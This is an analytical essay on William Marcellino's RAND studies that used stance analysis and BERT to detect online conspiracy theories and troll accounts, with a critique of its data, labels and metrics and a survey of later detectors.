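# William Marcellino's machine learning research on detecting online conspiracy theories

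## What the study set out to do, and what stance analysis is

A conspiracy theory explains events as the secret work of a powerful group. Such theories are much older than the internet, but social media carries them quickly to large audiences, and platforms have to decide what to do about the posts that spread them. Even a large staff of moderators can read only a fraction of what people write, so platforms and researchers use machine learning, in which software learns from examples how to sort new texts into classes.

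In 2020 Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on threats to people's safety online, asked RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, for help with this problem. The resulting report was *Detecting Conspiracy Theories on Social Media* (Marcellino, Helmus and colleagues, 2021). William Marcellino led the team, whose other members were Todd Helmus, Joshua Kerrigan, Hilary Reininger, Rouslan Karimov and Rebecca Ann Lawrence. They finished the work in January 2021, and RAND published it that April.

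Jigsaw wanted to know how to detect conspiracy talk across a whole platform and how such talk persuades people. To serve both aims, the team looked for a measurement that a classifier could use and a person could understand, since a program that outputs only "conspiracy" or "not conspiracy" is of little use to a health official who has to answer a worried parent. They chose a count of rhetorical features called stance, and applied it to posts about four theories (alien visits, the dangers of vaccines, the origin of COVID-19 and "white genocide"). They also reviewed 108 peer-reviewed studies of conspiracy theories on social media.

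### Topic and promotion

Topic detection finds posts about a conspiracy theory, while promotion detection finds posts that support it. Three invented posts show the difference: "Vaccines cause autism and the drug companies know it," "My aunt thinks vaccines cause autism. Don't be my aunt," and "Another large study finds no link between vaccines and autism." The words "vaccines" and "autism" are nearly enough to show that all three are about the same theory, but only the first post supports it. Vocabulary is much less help in detecting support, since people who mock or refute a claim usually have to repeat it.

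Marcellino and colleagues encountered this problem in their own data. Opponents of anti-vaccination posters used the phrase "vaccine injuries" to mock them, so it appeared on both sides of the argument. Sarcasm and quotation cause the same problem, and a human reader can also misread a post seen without the surrounding conversation. Some of the evidence may be outside the text, such as in a picture or video.

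A tool that finds topics can show a platform that talk about a theory is rising, but if the platform used it to remove posts, it would remove debunkers' posts along with believers'. The team hypothesized that people who promote a theory differ from everyone else in how they talk as well as in what they talk about, and that software can measure how they talk.

### From phrases to 119 scores

In this study, stance means the style and rhetorical function of a text, including how certain the writer sounds and whether they appeal to authority, express fear, tell a story or build an argument. RAND's stance analysis doesn't determine whether a text is for or against something, such as a candidate or a law, which is what "stance detection" usually means elsewhere in computer science.

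The method starts from a taxonomy of rhetorical functions developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. RAND's version has 15 parent categories, including emotion, time, reasoning, public values and narrative, which divide into 119 finer ones. Each category has a dictionary of words and phrases, and together the dictionaries contain many millions of entries. For example, "because" belongs to backward reasoning, from effect to cause, and "used to" belongs to looking back. The dictionaries group entries by function rather than subject, so "murder" and "illegal immigration" are both in public vice, the category for things that a society publicly condemns.

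RAND's text-analysis software, RAND-Lex, then matches a text against these dictionaries and weights the matches using TF-IDF. In its standard form, TF-IDF multiplies how often a feature occurs in a text by log(N/n), where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the feature. A feature present in every text has no weight, because log 1 is zero. Features that are frequent in a few texts and rare elsewhere get the most weight. Each text receives 119 scores, each between 0 and 100, and can score on many categories at once or on none. The analysis keeps small words, which text-processing programs often remove, because a phrase like "and so" marks a step in an argument.

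Take two invented sentences on one topic:

- Hedged: "I think maybe the virus came from a lab, or possibly from a market."
- Certain: "The virus definitely came from a lab, and the government hid that because the truth is really ugly."

Going by the published definitions, the main tags would be these:

| Sentence | Phrase | Category | Parent category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | "I think" | Personal disclosure | Personal perspective |
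| Hedged | "maybe" | Uncertainty | Personal perspective |
| Hedged | "possibly" | Contingency | Reasoning |
| Certain | "definitely" | Certainty | Personal perspective |
| Certain | "the government" | Authority sources | Public language |
| Certain | "because" | Reason backward | Reasoning |
| Certain | "really" | Intensity | Personal perspective |

Certainty alone does not mark a sentence as conspiratorial. When Marcellino and colleagues examined talk about the origin of COVID-19, they found it full of hedges such as "maybe", which they took as a possible sign of a theory still forming. A debunker who writes "the virus definitely did not come from a lab" also matches the certainty category, along with denial. No single category separates conspiracy talk from debunking, so if stance helps, it does so through patterns across many categories.

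Stance also depends on subject matter more than the word "style" suggests. The words "health" and "safety" count as public virtue, the category for things a society endorses, so a post about vaccines will tend to score in that category whatever its author believes.

To study persuasion, the team compared average scores between collections of posts, used a statistical test to find the categories that differed, and then read posts rich in those categories to interpret the differences. Public virtue language, for example, stood out in anti-vaccination talk. The team found that much of it came from parents who worried about their children's safety and contrasted that worry with doctors they did not trust.

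### Training and marking a classifier

The kind of classifier used here needs examples that people have already labelled. Software converts each example into numbers, which may be stance scores, and an algorithm adjusts the model's settings until its predictions fit the labels. Researchers hold back some of the examples, commonly a fifth, and test the finished model on them. The results estimate how well the model will do on new texts, but only if those texts resemble the examples.

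Suppose 50 of the 1,000 posts in the test set promote a conspiracy theory. The model flags 60 posts, 40 of them correctly.

- Precision is the share of flagged posts that the model rightly flagged: 40 of 60, or 67 percent.
- Recall is the share of promoting posts that the model caught: 40 of 50, or 80 percent.
- A false positive is a post that the model flagged although it promotes nothing. There are 20 of them.

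The model also missed 10 promoting posts, which are its false negatives. Its accuracy is 97 percent, but a program that never flagged anything would score 95 percent, so researchers often report other measures. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is about 73 percent here. The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is calculated from the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. It runs from -1 to 1, where 0 means no better than chance.

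### Hunting trolls with stance

Marcellino had already led two studies that used stance to find a different kind of deceptive talk. The UK Ministry of Defence commissioned one of them, *Human–machine detection of online-based malign information*, from RAND Europe. In it, Marcellino, Cox and colleagues (2020) set out to recognise Russian "trolls", false personas that workers at the Internet Research Agency ran during the 2016 US election.

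The researchers began with 775 known troll accounts that posed as American liberals or conservatives. They extracted key terms from the trolls' tweets and used them to collect tweets from 1.9 million other accounts. An algorithm that groups accounts by how often they interact found two large camps, supporters of Hillary Clinton and supporters of Donald Trump, which served as the authentic comparison. The team combined each account's tweets, split them into chunks of about 1,000 words and scored the chunks for stance. They then used only the stance scores to train a random forest, an algorithm in which many decision trees vote on the answer.

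The model reached an F1 score of 87 percent when separating trolls from authentic accounts, and 71 percent on the harder task of sorting accounts into four groups (left-wing troll, right-wing troll, liberal, conservative). Marcellino and colleagues call these figures accuracy in their summary, but F1 is a different measure. The results are good for a model that doesn't use topic words as such. Because the algorithm was simple, the team could also see which features mattered. Left-wing trolls relied on the first person, urgent phrases like "right now" and social roles such as "white cops", which together make up the online outrage story. Genuine liberals told such stories too, and when the model misclassified a liberal, it almost always labelled them a left-wing troll.

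Two cautions from this study are relevant to the later conspiracy study. The researchers wrote that they could not assess how valid the stance taxonomy is, only how well it works in practice. They also used chunks of 1,000 words because earlier linguistic research had found that features of this kind are fairly stable at that length and degrade at 500. The conspiracy study applied the same kind of measurement to single posts and excluded any longer than 500 words.

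### The 2020 election and a model that did not travel

In the next study, *Foreign Interference in the 2020 Election*, Marcellino, Johnson and colleagues looked for interference while the election was still under way. Working for the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, they collected 2.2 million tweets about the coming vote, posted by 630,391 accounts between 1 January and 6 May 2020. RAND released the results that October.

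The team trained its models on tweets from 2015 and 2016, including those of about 800 known trolls, in bundles of up to 800 words. The troll tweets had picked up extra hyperlinks when other researchers compiled them. The team removed these links because a model could have scored very well just by detecting them. The team also kept each author's texts entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, because the model might otherwise have learned to recognise individuals instead of trolls.

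This time the team paired stance analysis with a compact version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 that turns text into numbers reflecting the meaning of words in context. They tested stance and BERT separately and together. The table gives the MCC scores they reported, precision and recall calculated from their published counts on the held-back 2015–2016 texts, and the share of accounts in the 2020 data that each model labelled as trolls.

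| Information used | MCC | Precision | Recall | 2020 accounts labelled trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.80 | 69% | 95% | 26% |
| Stance | 0.81 | 70% | 97% | 54% |
| Language model and stance | 0.97 | 95% | 99% | 47% |
| Language model and account data | 0.58 | 43% | 92% | 10% |

Combining the language model with stance gave by far the best results on the old tweets. Adding stance cut false positives from 1,746 to 214, so it evidently picked up something the language model had missed. In the main text, Marcellino and colleagues report the improvement as a rise from 80 to 97 percent, having converted the MCC scores to percentages for general readers.

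Then the same combination labelled nearly half of the 2020 accounts as trolls, an implausible result. The team explains that the training data held everything each troll had tweeted, while the 2020 data held only what each account had said about the election, and sincere people sound like trolls in a heated partisan argument. The team had expected stance to work well on new conversations because they thought inflammatory style stays the same across subjects, but in this case it did not. The mismatch between the two datasets makes it hard to say how much stance itself contributed to the failure.

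The published findings about 2020 come from the model in the bottom row, which did not use stance. It combined the language model with counts of friends, followers and retweets. More than half of its flags on the test texts were wrong, and its overall accuracy was about 93 percent, lower than the 94 percent a program would get by never flagging anyone. The team used it to rank accounts rather than to determine which were trolls. They inspected 130 of the highest-ranked accounts by hand and judged that only two belonged to real people, though they relied on their own reading of the accounts rather than on a list of confirmed trolls.

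Marcellino's team completed the work for Jigsaw three months after RAND released the election study. The work again combined stance with BERT. Marcellino and colleagues suggest that stance might make models more durable, because the names and slang of conspiracy theories change faster than their rhetoric. They did not test this on posts from a later period.

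## Collecting and labelling posts about four conspiracy theories

Before they could train a classifier, the team needed thousands of example posts. Together with Jigsaw they settled on four theories:

- **Alien visitation:** aliens have come to Earth, and in many versions the government hides it.
- **Anti-vaccination:** vaccines are dangerous, and doctors or drug companies conceal the danger.
- **COVID-19 origins:** somebody made the virus, or the pandemic is a cover story for something else.
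- **White genocide:** the false and racist claim that campaigns are under way around the world to wipe out white people.

Marcellino and colleagues chose conspiracy theories about vaccination, white genocide and COVID-19 because the spread of these beliefs can cause social and physical harm. The pandemic was at its height while they worked. They included alien visitation as a contrast because it seemed relatively benign.

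### Searching, filtering and sampling

The team collected posts through Brandwatch, a company that tracks and archives social media. They searched English-language posts on Twitter, Reddit, blogs and more than a thousand forums. For each theory they wrote a query, read a sample of the results and revised the query until the results stayed on the subject. For COVID-19 they also searched a news archive for articles about the coronavirus and conspiracy, picked 11 of the 50 most relevant, and noted which theories the journalists mentioned.

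| Theory | Some of the search terms | Period in 2020 | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien visitation | aliens, ufo, roswell, crop circles, secret, government | 1 January to 31 March | about 30,000 |
| Anti-vaccination | vaccine, safety, harm, big pharma, cover-up, autism | 1 January to 31 March | about 160,000 |
| COVID-19 origins | coronavirus, lab, bioweapon, man-made, 5g, gates, deep state | 1 January to 16 April | about 60,000 |
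| White genocide | white genocide, white rights | 1 January to 31 March | about 50,000 |

Many search results were useless because they mocked or debunked a theory or were about something else, such as the television series *Roswell* in the case of some alien posts. To find more conspiratorial posts, the team used a Brandwatch machine-learning tool that finds posts similar to examples a user supplies. They skipped this step for COVID-19, where the plain search had worked well enough. For the other three theories, one classifier had therefore already filtered the posts before the team trained another. The data for those theories probably include few posts by believers that differed much from the examples.

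The team then removed duplicates, posts shorter than two words or longer than 500, and posts made up only of emojis or links. They also removed posts with the tags Reddit users add to mark sarcasm and posts with quotation marks around "white genocide". They removed all posts containing the word "conspiracy" because, they explain, real believers did not use it.

These last filters are a simple way to exclude critics, but a detector on a real platform would have to classify the posts they remove. Some would be easy, such as a headline about "the 5G conspiracy theory". It would be harder to classify a believer's post that says "they call it a conspiracy so you'll stop asking", or one that says "funny how every conspiracy turns out to be true", which could be sincere or a joke. The model wasn't trained on posts like these, and the test posts went through the same filters, so its test scores don't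 show how it would handle them.

Finally, the team took 30,000 posts for each theory and added 30,000 ordinary tweets, for a total of 150,000. A web page for a related article, RAND's *Conspiracy Theories Have Much in Common* (2021), describes all 150,000 as posts covering the four theories, but only 120,000 were. The alien search produced about 30,000 posts, as many as the team needed, yet Marcellino and colleagues write that their filters narrowed the results significantly. They don't make clear whether the counts in their table come from before or after the filtering.

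### What the posts were like

The team used the stance scores and their own reading to profile how people talked about each theory. They published paraphrases instead of quotations to protect people's privacy.

Anti-vaccination talk had the most distinctive profile. Parents in these posts worried about their children's safety, and they distrusted vaccine trials because they believed drug companies had run them. They also felt bullied by opponents who jeered at their stories of injured children, and they responded with anger and frustration at being ignored. They still accepted some authorities, often citing doctors and celebrities who agreed with them.

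People who posted about COVID-19 wrote about where the virus came from and rarely about symptoms, masks or the risk of infection. They blamed China, 5G phone networks and the "deep state", a supposed secret network inside the government. Few opponents argued with them. The team took the variety of culprits and the hedged language as signs that the theory was still forming.

White genocide talk was the most hostile of the four, with name-calling and open racism. Believers feared that other races would replace white people, and they were preoccupied with white women having relationships with Black men. The team saw no similar talk about white men and Black women. Despite the hostility, believers and critics debated each other, giving reasons, making jokes and occasionally thanking one another. Exchanges about vaccines were more one-sided.

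The posts about aliens differed from the other collections in many small ways rather than a few large ones, with phrases about distance ("travel to"), the past ("long ago") and possibility ("could be"). They also had the most language of "us" and "them". When the team read the posts, they found that people were mostly excited about the aliens. The hostility was towards the government, which many accused of a cover-up.

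The search terms produced some of these profiles. "Safety" was a search term for anti-vaccination posts, and it is also an entry in public virtue, the category that most distinguished them. Any post found by searching for "white genocide" contains "genocide", which counts as public vice, and "white", which counts as a concrete property. The team reports that white genocide talk had the highest public vice score of the four and that concrete properties were one of its defining features. Similarly, "man-made" was a search term for COVID-19 and was that group's most repeated phrase. The team doesn't report removing the search terms before scoring, which would have shown how much of each profile remained. The findings about bullying and real argument are more reliable because they come from reading the exchanges, and no search term selected for them.

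### Ordinary posts from 2015

The team reused a collection of random tweets from 2015 as its sample of ordinary talk. The tweets were spread evenly over months, weekdays and weekends, and times of day, and they covered a wide range of everyday subjects, such as sport, films and family. But they were five years older than the other posts and came only from Twitter, while the other posts came from many platforms.

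A model could separate many ordinary posts from the rest by their length, format or year without learning anything about conspiracy theories. Posts from 2015 couldn't mention COVID-19, and Twitter then limited tweets to 140 characters, while a blog post in the conspiracy collections could run to 500 words. In the election study, Marcellino's team had guarded against a similar shortcut by removing the extra links from the trolls' tweets. Here the team acknowledges the difference in platforms, arguing that a broad range of topics mattered more than a perfect match, but doesn't discuss the difference in years.

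The stance results may have the same problem. Recurring events, a category for words like "again", is among the features that most separated each of the four theories from ordinary tweets. Conspiracy theorists have no obvious reason to need such words more than other people do, and it seems more likely that longer posts have more room for them. A comparison set drawn from the same platforms in early 2020 would have shown which explanation is right.

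The mismatch is less of a problem when a model distinguishes posts that promote a theory from posts that only discuss it, because both kinds come from the same search.

### Who decided which posts promote a theory

Each post's topic label came from the search that found it. Labelling a post as promoting a theory requires a person's judgement, and for this label Marcellino and colleagues used a smaller set of posts that they had hand-picked as both describing and promoting a theory. They don't report the size of this set, the labellers' instructions, or how often two labellers agreed.

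Their test results do allow a partial count. The test set held 2,450 posts, of which 523 were ordinary tweets. Adding up the published results for the other 1,927 gives these totals:

| Theory | Promotes it | Does not promote it |
|---|---|---|
| Alien visitation | 242 | 260 |
| Anti-vaccination | 268 | 191 |
| COVID-19 origins | 214 | 259 |
| White genocide | 223 | 270 |
| Total | 947 | 980 |

If the team held back a fifth of the posts here, as they did with the full collection, the whole set had an estimated 12,000 posts, about 4,700 of which promoted a theory.

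The right-hand column is harder to interpret. The team found little opposition to the alien and COVID-19 theories, yet more than half of the test posts on each are labelled "does not promote", so most of these can't be rebuttals. They may be neutral remarks, questions or off-topic posts. Some may be promoting posts that nobody selected, since the team doesn't say whether a person also checked the non-promoting posts. For these two theories, the model may have learned to tell promoting posts from neutral or unrelated ones, which is easier than telling them from rebuttals that use the same words.

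Agreement between labellers matters because it shows how well anyone could do the task. Researchers often measure it with Cohen's kappa, (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the share of posts on which two people agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two people each mark half the posts as promoting a conspiracy theory and agree on 80 percent of them, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. With labels like that, many of a model's apparent errors would be on posts where people also disagree. Marcellino and colleagues note that best practice for their literature review called for two independent reviewers, which they lacked the resources for, but they make no similar statement about labelling the posts.

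### The laboratory hypothesis

The COVID-19 label has another problem, which has grown since 2021. The search terms included "lab" and "man-made", and the team counts the idea that the virus escaped from the Wuhan Institute of Virology as an early conspiracy theory. An accidental escape is a very different claim from a bioweapon or a plot involving phone masts.

WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), the work of a panel of outside experts advising the World Health Organization, keeps such claims apart:

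| Claim | The panel's assessment |
|---|---|
| The virus spread to people from animals | Best supported by the available evidence |
| It escaped in a laboratory or fieldwork accident | Neither ruled out nor proved |
| Scientists deliberately altered it, and it then escaped | No scientific evidence favours this over natural change |
| Someone released it as a weapon | Not among the panel's hypotheses |
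| 5G networks caused the illness | Not among the panel's hypotheses |

The panel could not properly assess the possibility of a laboratory accident because China had not supplied staff health records or safety documents for the Wuhan laboratories. When WHO (2025) announced the findings, its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that all hypotheses, including a lab leak, had to remain under consideration. Later, in *COVID's origins*, an article in *Nature*, 23 of the panel's 27 original members repeated that most of the peer-reviewed evidence points to an animal source.

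The US government has gone further with an official White House web page, *Lab Leak* (2025), which presents a leak as the true origin of the virus. In June 2026 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released hundreds of pages of documents and accused Anthony Fauci, a leading US health official during the pandemic, of steering the spy agencies away from the idea, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory*. A month later Carlson (2026) wrote in *Animal spillover?* that the release of Fauci's pandemic diaries had rekindled the debate. The WHO panel and the White House disagree about what probably happened, but both treat a laboratory accident as a serious possibility.

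A post from March 2020 saying "maybe it got out of a lab" could therefore have been labelled as conspiracy theory in the training data. Some of the hedging the team noticed may have been reasonable doubt. It's unclear how many posts this affects, but the number may be small, because the team's own list of claims doesn't include a simple accident. The most prominent claims on it are a man-made virus, a Chinese bioweapon, a product of the deep state and a cover-up of illness from 5G. Because all the claims share one label, anyone who wanted to remove the laboratory-accident posts and retrain the model would first have to read and relabel the COVID-19 collection.

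### Whether alien belief is harmless

Marcellino and colleagues called talk about aliens innocuous because it had no antisocial side and posed no direct threat to public health. That is a fair description of the posts. Whether the belief itself is harmless is a separate question, and Jigsaw already had some evidence about it.

In 2019 Jigsaw and the consultancy ReD Associates set out to learn which conspiracy theories are harmful. *Fighting Conspiracy Theories Online at Scale* (Park, Zax and Goldberg, 2020) describes how five researchers interviewed 42 believers in the United States and Britain, in visits lasting several hours. The researchers recruited believers in two theories they presumed harmful, white genocide and the idea that mass shootings are staged. For comparison, they recruited people with beliefs they presumed harmless, such as that the Earth is flat or that aircraft spray mind-controlling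 chemicals.

The distinction did not hold. A woman in Montana, whom the researchers call Jennifer, believed the Earth was flat. She thought a cabal was hiding the truth and that its members were probably Jews. She said she would attack one of them if she had the chance, and would regard this as self-defence. A woman near San Diego, called Lois, believed the theory about aircraft chemicals because of a video. The researchers asked her to look into the subject again for a week, and by the end she was 80 to 90 percent sure the theory was false. Park and colleagues concluded that any theory could become harmful at its extreme, and that what mattered was how far it had taken over a person's life.

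The interviews are limited evidence. The researchers looked for people who might act on their beliefs, so they probably met more committed believers than a random sample would include. They also relied on what people said they would do, and alien visitation was not one of the theories they recruited for. Still, they presented their conclusion to Jigsaw, Google and YouTube in December 2019, before anyone wrote the posts that RAND collected.

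Enders, Klofstad and Uscinski (2024), in *The relationship between conspiracy theory beliefs and political violence*, used four surveys of about 2,000 Americans each. The surveys covered 44 theories in all and included a question on whether violence is sometimes an acceptable way for Americans to express disagreement with the government. For 42 of the theories, people who believed the theory more strongly were more likely to agree that it is. The average correlation was 0.30, so belief in a typical theory accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in the answers. Less popular theories tended to correlate more strongly with accepting violence, and the strongest correlation, 0.51, was for the belief that people have deliberately exaggerated the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust.

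Enders and colleagues list their survey questions in order of results, apparently from the strongest link with support for violence to the weakest. Hidden dangers of vaccines come 10th, and two versions of the idea that elites are replacing white people come 11th and 13th. The deliberate release of the coronavirus is 19th, hidden contact with aliens 21st, and 5G as a cause of the virus's spread 28th. Alien belief therefore ranks in the middle, between the two COVID-19 claims. The comparison is rough, because the alien question dates from March 2020 and the vaccine and replacement questions from May 2022. The link between conspiracy thinking in general and support for violence grew between 2012 and 2022, so the alien result may have been stronger if measured in 2022.

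These results give little support for treating belief in hidden aliens as a harmless exception, but they don't show that it makes anyone violent. Enders and colleagues stress that most believers never act on their beliefs, and that people who already accept violence may be drawn to conspiracy theories. Marcellino's team labelled posts by theory and by whether they promoted it, but not by harm, so a classifier trained on these labels can't distinguish harmful posts from harmless ones.

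## Building and testing the hybrid model

The hybrid model processes each post along two branches, one for meaning and one for stance, and then combines the results. The invented post "Vaccines cause autism and the drug companies know it" would pass through it like this:

1. Software splits the post into words and parts of words and replaces each with an identifying number.
2. On the first branch, BERT turns these into 768 numbers that represent what the post means. An added layer condenses them to 128.
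3. On the second branch, the proxy stance model estimates the post's 119 stance scores. Another added layer turns these into a second list of 128 numbers.
4. The model joins the two lists and passes them through a shared layer.
5. The path then divides. One set of layers gives a score to each of the four theories and to ordinary talk, and the other gives scores between 0 and 1 for promotion.

The right answers for this post would be "anti-vaccination" and "promotes".

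Marcellino and colleagues used a standard version of BERT with 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It has 12 blocks that each revise the numbers representing each word based on the other words, so "shots" ends up with different numbers in a post about vaccines than in one about basketball. Google had trained BERT mainly on Wikipedia, plus a smaller collection of e-books.

The added layers are much simpler. Each one calculates f(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list of numbers, W and b are parameters, and f is a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The team trained the topic and promotion outputs together, expecting the easier task to help with the harder one. They gave topic more weight at first, then shifted weight to the smaller set of posts they had hand-picked as promoting a theory.

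### A stand-in for RAND-Lex

Instead of transferring RAND-Lex's stance dictionaries to Google, the team trained a small neural network to imitate RAND-Lex's scores, using posts it had already scored. This proxy takes up to 300 words or word parts, represents each by 128 numbers, and passes them through three layers to produce 119 outputs, each between 0 and 100. The team then froze the proxy so that training the rest of the hybrid couldn't change what the outputs meant.

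The proxy had an average error of 2.7 percent on posts outside its training data. The worst category, words for numbers, was off by 8.5 percent. When the team rescaled the scores relative to the largest one, the average error fell to 0.03 percent. They considered this figure more important because they cared about how a post's stance scores compare with one another.

Both figures may make the proxy look more accurate than it is. The published chart compares RAND-Lex's average score in each category with the proxy's. A program that gave every post RAND-Lex's average scores would match the chart perfectly but be useless to a classifier, which needs accurate scores for each post. The team doesn't separately report the proxy's accuracy on individual posts.

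They also removed punctuation and capital letters before training the proxy. Some stance categories, such as questions and quotation, depend partly on punctuation, so the proxy can only infer them from the words. That is a disadvantage when critics quote a claim to reject it.

### Results on 2,450 posts

The team tested stance alone, BERT alone and the hybrid on the same 2,450 held-back posts.

| Model | Topic: accuracy | Topic: MCC | Promotion: accuracy | Promotion: MCC |
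|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Hybrid | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

All three models beat the 21 percent accuracy that a program would get by always choosing the most common topic. The hybrid improved most over BERT on posts about aliens, identifying 87 percent of them compared with BERT's 52 percent. COVID-19 remained the hardest topic, with the hybrid identifying 61 percent of posts and BERT 44 percent. Marcellino and colleagues suggest that stance helped there by picking up appeals to medical authority ("my cousin is a scientist"), but they did not test this explanation.

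Promotion was harder to detect. Only 947 of the 2,450 posts promoted a theory, so a program that always answered "no" would have an accuracy of 0.61, and BERT's 0.64 is barely better. The model using stance alone did worse than that program because it flagged more than nine posts in ten as promoting a theory.

The team published the promotion results separately for each theory and for ordinary tweets. Added together, they give these totals:

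| | BERT | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting posts flagged | 781 | 636 |
| Promoting posts missed | 166 | 311 |
| Other posts flagged (false positives) | 719 | 312 |
| Other posts not flagged | 784 | 1,191 |
| Precision | 52% | 67% |
| Recall | 82% | 67% |

The hybrid cut false positives by 57 percent, somewhat better than the team's description of "generally cutting them in half". But it missed nearly twice as many promoting posts, including 95 of 214 on COVID-19. In a note to the chart, the team mentions the extra misses and suggests that some stance features are common to both kinds of post and add noise. In their summary, they mention only the drop in false positives. The F1 score improved only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67.

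The hybrid compares better with BERT when the 523 ordinary tweets are excluded. Those tweets are easy to reject, and differences in date and platform may make them easier still. Without them, the task is to tell promoting posts from other posts about the same four theories, which is what the team set out to do. BERT's MCC then falls from 0.35 to 0.19, while the hybrid's falls from 0.46 to 0.41, so the hybrid's lead widens from 0.11 to 0.22.

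### Whether stance caused the improvement

The hybrid was clearly better on these posts, but the test doesn't establish that stance was the reason.

The hybrid's improvement could also come from a different decision threshold, the score above which a model flags a post. BERT flagged 1,500 posts and the hybrid 948. Raising BERT's threshold would also have reduced its false positives, though it would have missed more promoting posts, even without adding stance. The team reports results at only one threshold for each model. If the scores for promoting posts and for other posts follow bell curves of equal width, BERT would have caught roughly 540 promoting posts at the threshold where it matched the hybrid's 312 false positives. The hybrid caught 636. So the threshold probably accounts for some of the drop in false positives but not for the whole improvement.

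A more serious problem is that BERT was not fully trained for the task. Researchers normally fine-tune BERT, which means they continue training it on examples of the task. In the main text, Marcellino and colleagues write that training BERT for a specific purpose was outside the scope of the study, but their technical appendix says that they did some training of the BERT branch on the broadest set of conspiracy data and then froze it. They concede that a fully trained BERT might well have matched the hybrid, though they expected this to take a lot of time and computing. Their own models each took about eight hours to train on one graphics processor.

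The hybrid also had more parts than BERT alone, and the team had trained one of them, the proxy, on posts from the conspiracy collection. The proxy may have added knowledge of how people write on social media, which BERT would not have learned from an encyclopaedia. The team did not test this with a control model, which could have added to BERT a branch of the same size, trained on the same posts to predict something other than stance. If that model had done as well as the hybrid, stance would explain little of any gain over BERT.

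The results for stance alone also fit poorly with the team's hypothesis. They had introduced stance mainly to detect promotion, but by itself it was moderately useful for detecting topic and almost useless for detecting promotion. Since some stance categories partly record subject matter, stance may have helped the hybrid by adding information about topic. But a feature that is useless alone can still help in combination with others. Language of certainty, for instance, might be informative only once BERT has identified the claim the writer is certain about.

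### Whether the model is interpretable

Marcellino and colleagues also argue that stance makes the model easier to understand. The stance features are 119 named categories that a person can read, while BERT is a black box. They write that they could see how the model weighted different stance features, and they published a chart of "stance importance" for each theory.

According to their captions, however, the charts compare collections of posts. For each category, the team calculated A/B − 1, where A is its score in posts about a theory and B is its score in ordinary tweets. If public vice scored 4.4 in the posts about a theory and 4.0 in ordinary tweets, the result would be 10 percent. The team could have made the same charts without building a classifier. A category can differ sharply between two collections without influencing the model's decisions, for example because BERT already supplies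 the same information.

The charts also don't compare posts that promote a theory with posts that reject it. They might help explain why a model classified a post as being about vaccines, but a moderator would want to know why it classified the post as promoting a conspiracy theory.

The written findings are also inconsistent. The strongest sign of anti-vaccination talk is public virtue in the summary and the modelling chapter, but public vice, such as injury and death, in the appendix.

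The hybrid mixes all 119 scores in the first layer after the proxy, so unlike the random forest in the troll study, it has no single number that represents the weight of certainty or fear. The team could have measured a category's importance directly by shuffling its scores among the test posts and seeing how much worse the model did. The comparisons between collections are still useful for describing how people talk, but they don't explain the model's decisions.

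### Later detectors

Later researchers did train BERT and its successors for this kind of task. Diab, Nefriana and Lin (2024), in *Classifying Conspiratorial Narratives at Scale*, used 750 posts from three Reddit forums about conspiracy theories. Five trained coders labelled the early batches, and the two most reliable then labelled the last 500 posts. A third of the posts promoted a conspiracy theory, and the rest included debunking, criticism and genuine questions. Diab and colleagues compared several trained models with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, which they only prompted to classify whether each post described a conspiracy theory.

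| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained | 67% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa, trained | 70% | 74% | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5, no training examples | 73% | 73% | 0.73 | 0.80 |

RoBERTa is an improved version of BERT. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen post that promotes a conspiracy theory higher than a randomly chosen post that doesn't. It doesn't depend on any one threshold, so it would have helped to settle the question about the RAND results. Training took about four hours on one graphics card. Although the dataset was small, this short training time suggests that fine-tuning BERT needn't have been the large investment that Marcellino's team expected.

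RoBERTa tended to flag any post that mentioned a well-known theory, whatever the writer thought of it, and to miss new theories. GPT-3.5 took sarcasm literally and missed rhetorical questions. It also found conspiracies in plain headlines, such as one reporting that Michael Flynn had called for martial law. Giving GPT-3.5 the coders' instructions step by step lowered its F1 score to 0.65.

Diab and colleagues also tried their RoBERTa model on tweets from another team's dataset. Its precision was 91 percent, but it found only 56 percent of the tweets that promoted conspiracy theories. Its F1 score of 0.69 was close to the 0.75 of a model trained on those tweets, so some of what RoBERTa had learned carried over to a new platform.

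None of this shows whether features like stance would improve a model already trained for the task. George, Ahrens and colleagues (2024) examined a similar question in *Conspiracy Detection Beyond Text*. They trained RoBERTa on tweets about climate change, COVID-19 and Jeffrey Epstein, then added scores for emotions and for moral themes such as care, harm and cheating. The text-only model had an F1 score of 0.78 on the test set. All 12 combinations of added features improved on that score, and the best combination, care and harm, reached 0.90.

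That is the best evidence for the hybrid idea, but it is fragile. The researchers tested on about 156 of their 1,558 tweets, so a few tweets could change the score noticeably. On a second set of the same size, which they used during training to choose the best version of each model, the text-only model scored 0.82 and adding care and harm made almost no difference. The labels also recorded whether a tweet contained a conspiracy theory, which isn't quite the same as whether the writer supported it.

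A larger test came in 2026 from SemEval, a regular series of language-processing competitions. Teams in its PsyCoMark task had to detect whether a Reddit comment expresses a conspiracy belief. The data were more than 4,100 short statements that Reddit users had written to accompany links or pictures. According to PsyCoMark's *Dataset Description*, native English speakers recruited through the website Prolific labelled each statement "conspiracy", "not conspiracy" or "can't tell". They also marked the supposed actors, actions, victims, effects and evidence.

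Several teams took approaches that bear on the RAND study:

- Marhoefer, Suvakovic and colleagues (2026), in *UCSC NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 10*, trained RoBERTa on the text alone.
- Rabehi, Plenk and Han (2026), in *Team Macaroni at SemEval-2026 Task 10*, built a hybrid of ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, and hand-designed linguistic features.
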